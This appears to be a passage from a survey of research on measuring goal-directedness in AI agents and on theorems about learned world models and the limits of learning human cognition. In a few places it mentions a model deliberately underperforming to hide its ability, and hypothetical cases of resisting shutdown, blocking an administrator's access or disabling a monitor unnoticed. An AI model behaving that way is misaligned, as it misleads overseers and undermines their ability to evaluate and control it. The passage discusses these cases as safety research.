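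where the sum runs over all available actions d′. With β at 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the policy comes closer to always taking the best action, and a negative β describes a policy that tends to take the worst. The score of an observed policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions, and the average is over what π actually does.

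For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 percent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, about 0.69, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies negative scores.

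Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions (a hundred two-way choices allow up to 69), so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable.

For a sequence of decisions with a known utility function, the computation goes as follows:

1. Start with some β.
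2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the policy π_β, counting the later utility that each action makes available.
3. Compare the expected utility of π_β with that of the observed policy. Raise β if the observed policy earns more, and lower it if it earns less.
4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate how much better than chance π_β predicts the observed actions.

If the utility function is unknown, the researcher chooses *target variables* that it might depend on and searches for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. For the cheese, only three possibilities matter: the utility function can reward getting it, penalize getting it or ignore it. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the search adjusts its parameters along with β. The search can stop before it finds the highest score, so the result is only a lower bound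 on that score.

The targets must leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. One would have to score it on the text's effects, such as whether a program runs.

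### Easy goals and odd mistakes

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without wind blowing it over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
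| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those squares were its only goal. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the actual reward gives, so it probably missed the best utility function.

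A policy that acted at random in a tenth of its steps scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, although the search found another utility function for which it scored 26.1. The actual reward probably scored low because disastrous mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones under π_β, whereas this policy made mistakes regardless of how harmful they were, even beside the cliff. A low score can therefore mean that a system makes mistakes in an unexpected pattern.

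MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a policy can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Researchers can therefore find signs of long-term goals without waiting for long-term outcomes. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system has goals beyond tomorrow.

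### Whether language models use what they can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may score low on MEG however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove ability from the measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute

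GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. The model could measure a block any number of times, and averaging nine measurements cut the typical error to a third. A separate task tested the model's measuring ability by recording its errors in finding one block's height. A simulated builder then made errors of that size and chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The model's score is its improvement over random choice divided by the simulated builder's improvement. If there are four blocks and the average tower is 15 centimeters for random choice, 16.8 for the simulated builder and 16.2 for the model, the score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures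 poorly still scores 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

A second task gave the model the blocks' heights and asked it to plan two towers of nearly equal height, which takes careful thought. A third task also required the model to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the earlier ones, with the heights unknown. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks.

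Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

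To test whether the longer conversation had confused the models, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The score depends on a model doing its best on the subtasks. If it holds back, the estimate of its ability falls and its score rises. This was a small worry with stacking blocks in 2025, but Claude Mythos's deliberately worse solution, described earlier, shows that a later model can hide its ability. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly goal-directed, or it may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

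### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases concern goals whose outcome the system can't affect. If a mouse's goal is to get cheese in a grid that has none, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. Random movement is also optimal if the goal is to reach a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes.

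MEG gives 0 in both cases because, when every policy earns the same utility, the only policy left for the comparison is the random one, which predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behavior counts as equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless if the score measures evidence, because a mouse that can't affect an outcome can't give any evidence about whether it wants that outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle such cases better, but its formula, as written, divides zero by zero, since full use of ability earns no more than acting at random.

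Their objection about how broadly to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or to store it, or just to stop being hungry, and each of these goals would produce the same run. MacDermott and colleagues' grid has the same problem, since heading for the nearest goal squares fits both a broad goal and a narrow one. An experimenter can separate any two goals by finding a situation where they would lead to different actions, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. No series of experiments will separate all of them, but arguments about danger rarely depend on doing so. If a language model blocks an administrator's access to its server, its developers need to know whether it would do so again once its task is finished, which they can test.

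Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, where each sees what the other does and only one can have the cheese. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or can't smell it, and the first may have anticipated that reasoning. Each policy now depends on the other, and the known methods for solving such games become unworkable as the number of possible strategies grows. A researcher can make the score computable again by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment. The score then applies only when the rival follows that policy, which is a serious limit for AI agents that deal with people and with one another.

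### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of objection to agency as a whole. They start from four conditions that an agent must meet, and argue that to check each one, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings. | Where the boundary runs, for example whether a person's stick belongs to the person |
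| It is the source of its own actions. | Which causal variables to include |
| It has a goal. | What makes a goal meaningful, since a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
| It adapts its behavior to what it receives. | Which changes in behavior count as adapting |

Together these choices make up a *reference frame*. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their criterion depends on such choices, since adding or removing a variable can change which part of the system counts as the decision-maker. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

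A measure of goal-directedness can be useful even if it depends on a frame, just as a car's speed relative to the road is useful to its driver. But physics has formulas for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such formulas for goal-directedness. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers drew the same boundary, chose the same variables and considered the same goals.

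Some frames are better than others. Allowing agents to change their goal made the triangle's turn towards a second balloon far more predictable than any device explanation did. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible rule for choosing a frame, but they leave open which rules are defensible. An argument about AI also determines much of the frame. If the worry is that a deployed system will keep running against its operators' wishes, the boundary should include the software around the model, because a script that restarts the model after every crash can keep the system going whatever the model's own goals are. The target variable is whether the system is running, and the relevant situations are those where someone tries to stop it.

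### Whether agency has a formal core

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a single exact definition underlies all these measures. He compares agency to concepts such as democracy, which philosophers haven't managed to formalize, and treats it as a cluster of traits. Kenton and colleagues list the six he proposed in 2020: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. *Scale* refers to the size and time span of the outcomes that influence a system's choices. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that one arrives, but most people would never think of it. A machine might plan well and still pursue its goals in the limited way most people do. Ngo wants to find traits that add a lot of danger but little usefulness, and to design training that avoids them.

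Adam Shimi, who has reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, expects to find a basic concept close to the human case that researchers can then adapt to alignment. He agrees with Ngo that the definition should depend on its purpose, but they disagree about whether to look for the common core first. Shimi thinks researchers don't yet understand the separate traits well enough to train against them.

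Carnap's account allows either a single score or separate measures, and the choice depends partly on whether the traits occur together. If they do, one score can represent them all, but if a system can have strong planning and little scale, a single score will hide the difference that matters most for safety. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides goal-directed behavior into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. It also reports a ranking of how stable a system's purpose is, rising from purely reactive behavior through goals that a user can easily redirect to goals that hold within a single context.

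### From a score to a new task

Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of their tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when they measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This supports the modest prediction that a model that uses its abilities well on one of these tasks will also do so on a similar one. However, all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks, and the researchers would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before relying on the measure.

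Performance can shift even between similar tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent coped well with changes that kept a task equally difficult and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But its behavior changed with the task's difficulty and with irrelevant cues that looked like goals. A low score on a harder task may therefore reflect the difficulty or a distraction.

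A high MEG score has a narrower use, because it describes behavior only in the situations the policy reaches. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the world. The agent that ran to the right-hand end of each level would have scored high for pursuing the coin as long as the coin was there. Moving the coin, the kind of change that Kenton and colleagues' criterion calls for, showed that the agent was not pursuing it.

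None of these scores by itself predicts whether a model will resist being switched off. A high score on Everitt and colleagues' tasks suggests that the model works hard at what a user asks, so it might resist an interruption or it might comply promptly when told to stop. To find out, an experimenter could vary whether the model's actions can affect the shutdown, tell the model whether they can, and see whether it takes those actions only when they work.

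## Two theorems about what learning must produce and what it cannot

A model that resists shutdown only when resistance would work must have some information about what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve many multi-step goals has a great deal of this information, and that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices alone. According to another proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), no method of learning from data can produce humanlike or human-level cognition in a realistic amount of time.

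### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, where P(s′ | s, a) is the fixed probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, so no action is irreversible.

A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, next or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and their number is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

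P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible policy achieves it)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If the best policy would repair the machine 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 has to repair it at least 60 percent of the time. The definition requires only competence. It doesn't require an internal search or obedience to the axioms of expected utility, which language models only partly satisfy.

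A *world model*, in this theorem, is a set of estimates of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines such estimates, each with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. This limit shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. An agent has learned to use the door, and an observer who doesn't know the probability wants to get it from the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

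- Turn left first, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times.
- Turn right first, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than k times.

The agent's first move reveals which alternative it is pursuing. When k is 0, it turns right, because the door is almost certain to open at least once. The observer then raises k by one and asks again, until the agent turns left. A perfect agent does so when k reaches 70, the median number of openings. An agent with a failure rate of one half may pursue either alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it may switch anywhere from 68 to 72. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate within two percentage points of the truth. (The general formula allows 6.5 points here, since 100 presses make a goal of depth 201.)

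The procedure is much less informative about rare events. If pressing the button has one chance in 1,000 of breaking the door, the formula allows an error of almost half a percentage point, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true value. A highly competent agent may therefore lack information about unlikely accidents, including those that matter most.

"World model" has many meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. In the theorem, an agent has a world model if it contains the information needed for prediction, whether or not it uses that information to predict. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would therefore contain a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that an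 agent plans with its model.

The result is still more informative than the representation theorems for expected utility. With those theorems, one can attribute beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts at random, and the beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Here the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones, because the definition of the agent requires actual success. If one assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model, the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs.

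### An experiment in a small random world

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and the procedure used only the choices the agents made afterwards. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of training data | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
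|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals however much data they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, apparently because the agents did well on average. In 10,000 steps, an agent tried each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, so the procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything the best-trained agents had learned.

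But these agents planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a model, but only the proof supports the claim that a network trained without a built-in model would develop one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem has an important exception for agents whose goals depend only on the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at all such goals reveals nothing about the size of any single probability. An agent that gets only one press, for example, needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to open the door, but not how likely. It would press the same button whether the probabilities were 60 and 50 percent or 6 and 5 percent. Goals with many steps are different because they make the agent compare a probability with a count.

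Doing well after the environment changes requires more knowledge. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, an earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, proves that agents that can do this must have learned approximately what causes what. Someone who knows only that storms follow a falling barometer can plan a picnic, but may be wrong about the weather after a child has tampered with the barometer. An agent can therefore achieve many goals in one environment and still fail when somebody alters how that environment works.

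### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between turning left and turning right would have at least half the best possible chance of success whatever k was, and its choices would reveal nothing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below one half, an observer who knows how often the agent makes each choice can still recover the probabilities, though less accurately.

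Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose another button works 20 percent of the time. A perfect agent would rather aim for seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) than for one success (0.20), but would rather aim for one success than for eight failures in a row (0.17). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the button's success rate is between about 0.188 and 0.203. Each goal here has only two acceptable sequences, whereas more than 10²⁵ sequences of 100 presses have at most 70 openings.

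The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state of the world, because the goals refer to the true states, including those the agent can't detect, and have no deadline. Wandering at random therefore brings the agent to the button as often as necessary, and it only has to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. It may even achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

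Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of what the agent will observe, which is more useful in practice. They assume the observer can reset the environment and return the agent to the same situation, at least approximately. This is easy when the agent is working with a program in a test environment, but impossible when it is dealing with a real customer.

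### What a recovered model offers safety work

Some safety proposals depend on a predictive model of an AI system's environment, so that people can check a plan before the system carries it out. Building such a model is hard, and capable agents may come to understand their environment better than their supervisors do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

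However, the procedure has to estimate each probability separately. The test world had 2,000 of them and a realistic one would have far more, so practical use would need a very different algorithm. The procedure also requires the agent to pursue the goals the observer gives it. A model that deliberately does worse than it could, as Claude Mythos did on one task, would give misleading answers. The recovered probabilities describe what actions lead to, not what the agent wants, so an observer might learn from them that an agent has the information needed to disable a monitor unnoticed, but not whether it would.

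A language model that works on software meets some of the theorem's conditions better than others.

| Condition | Language model working on software |
|---|---|
| It accepts any goal of the required kind. | Mostly, because a user can describe the goal in words. |
| The effects of actions don't change. | Roughly, unless other people are editing the same files. |
| Every state is reachable from every other. | No, for instance after it deletes data without a backup. |
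| It sees the full state. | Rarely, though resets may make up for this. |
| Its failure rate is below some limit on every goal up to depth n. | Unknown, and success on most goals wouldn't establish it. |

The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to such a model. But the theorem and the experiment together make it likely that a model that completes long and varied tasks in an environment has learned a lot about how that environment works. This supports looking for world models inside networks, as the Sokoban studies described earlier did.

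### Human behavior as a learning problem

The other theorem starts from van Rooij and colleagues' thought experiment about an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They call Ingenia's task *AI-by-Learning*.

A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a set B of possible behaviors, people might show those in a smaller set B_s. Ingenia receives examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviors, and has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

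P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement over that rate. ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If people would show 5 of 100 possible behaviors and ε(n) is 1/n, a program for 1,000-bit situations has to be right only 5.1 percent of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

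A method is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proof that no tractable method exists goes as follows:

1. Take a source of bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to find out which.
2. This problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof relies here on Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.
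3. Suppose that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning existed. Give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, none does. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

The conclusion follows if NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithm, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are "at best decoys". They extend this inference to single capacities such as language and perception. They object to the claim that engineers will inevitably build human-like cognition soon. They don't deny that cognition may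 be a kind of computation, and they want cognitive scientists to keep using computational ideas to explain it.

Even if the proof applied to human behavior, it would concern how the running time grows, not how long any particular case takes. For example, a running time of n raised to the power log log n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but with base-2 logarithms it is only about 9 billion steps when n is 1,000, which a computer can do in seconds. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't show that situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of computing.

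### Which data the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic problem. The informal argument takes D to be the distribution of human behavior, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can generate. Step 3 feeds the learning method artificial strings unrelated to human behavior, so that step works only if the method has to succeed on every distribution a fast program can generate. A method that learned only human behavior could fail on those strings without contradiction.

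To show this, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify these images, although neural networks have done so for years. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof actually establishes that no tractable method learns every rule that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists already believed.

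*The subset parity learning problem* describes a simple rule that ordinary gradient-based training fails to learn. Some positions in a string of bits are secretly chosen, and the label records whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. With 100 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices. Yet a program that treats each example as a linear equation can find the secret positions from little more than 100 examples. Whether a rule can be learned in practice therefore depends on whether the method suits it, as convolutional networks suit photographs.

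Protein folding is a similar case. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that evolution kept only proteins that fold reliably, which form "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". DeepMind's AlphaFold could therefore succeed at predicting the structures of proteins that exist even though the general problem is hard, and its success doesn't show that folding is easy in general.

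One answer to Guerzhoy is that the proof covers only data that a fast program can generate, rather than completely arbitrary data. But such a program can also generate the outputs of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that human behavior is unpredictable in that way.

A better answer is that human behavior includes almost everything. van Rooij and colleagues point out that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so someone could encrypt messages by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms, and notes that the task might become easier if the data included their written working or a program for the same algorithm. If the data left out a secret key, learning would fail, but this limit would be uninteresting, because people can't predict a stranger's encrypted messages either.

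Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behavior is tractable. A repaired proof of intractability would need to describe that behavior mathematically and show that even learning methods well suited to it must fail.

### Humanlike and human-level

The standard in AI-by-Learning is so low that language models appear to meet it for written text. Suppose a model chooses the next word from 50,000 candidates, 50 of which would be natural. Random guessing would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, and any chatbot that writes readable sentences does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such observations by arguing that models seem humanlike only until someone tests them rigorously. Rigorous tests find differences, such as the moral judgments described earlier that changed with the order of the stories. But models still perform above chance despite those differences, and the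 conclusion would require them to perform at chance.

The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) observes that AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits people expected from fast algorithms for NP-hard problems, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Many useful problems can therefore become easy without problems designed to be hard becoming easy too. By the end of that year, AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

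A system that proves such theorems may think nothing like a person, so its existence doesn't refute a claim about humanlike cognition. But van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if the same proof covered both. AI-by-Learning is about matching what people do, and a system can exceed people at a task without matching them. Even a correct proof that no machine can imitate people would do little to reassure someone worried about machines that outperform people.

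### Every agent, or every source of data

Richens and colleagues prove that every agent meeting certain conditions has a recoverable world model, so anyone who shows that a particular agent meets those conditions can conclude that it has one. The intractability proof shows only that every fast learning method fails on some source of data. Human behavior is one source among countless others, much as the everyday world is only one of the computable environments that AIXI considers, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that learns human behavior.

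Checking the conditions of the world-model theorem from behavior is difficult because an agent's failure rate compares its success with that of the best possible policy, and calculating the best possible success usually requires the probabilities that the procedure is supposed to recover. The condition is therefore easiest to check in games and simulations, where those probabilities are already known and there is no need to recover them. In an unfamiliar environment, an observer can test the recovered model instead. If the agent's choices imply that a button works 70 percent of the time, the observer can press it 100 times and count how often it works.

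The intractability proof applies to human behavior only if that behavior is among the hard sources, and experiments with trained models can't show that it is. If a model learns to predict some human behavior, that behavior was learnable at the scale of the experiment. If the model fails, another method might still succeed, just as solving linear equations works on the parity problem where gradient-based training fails.
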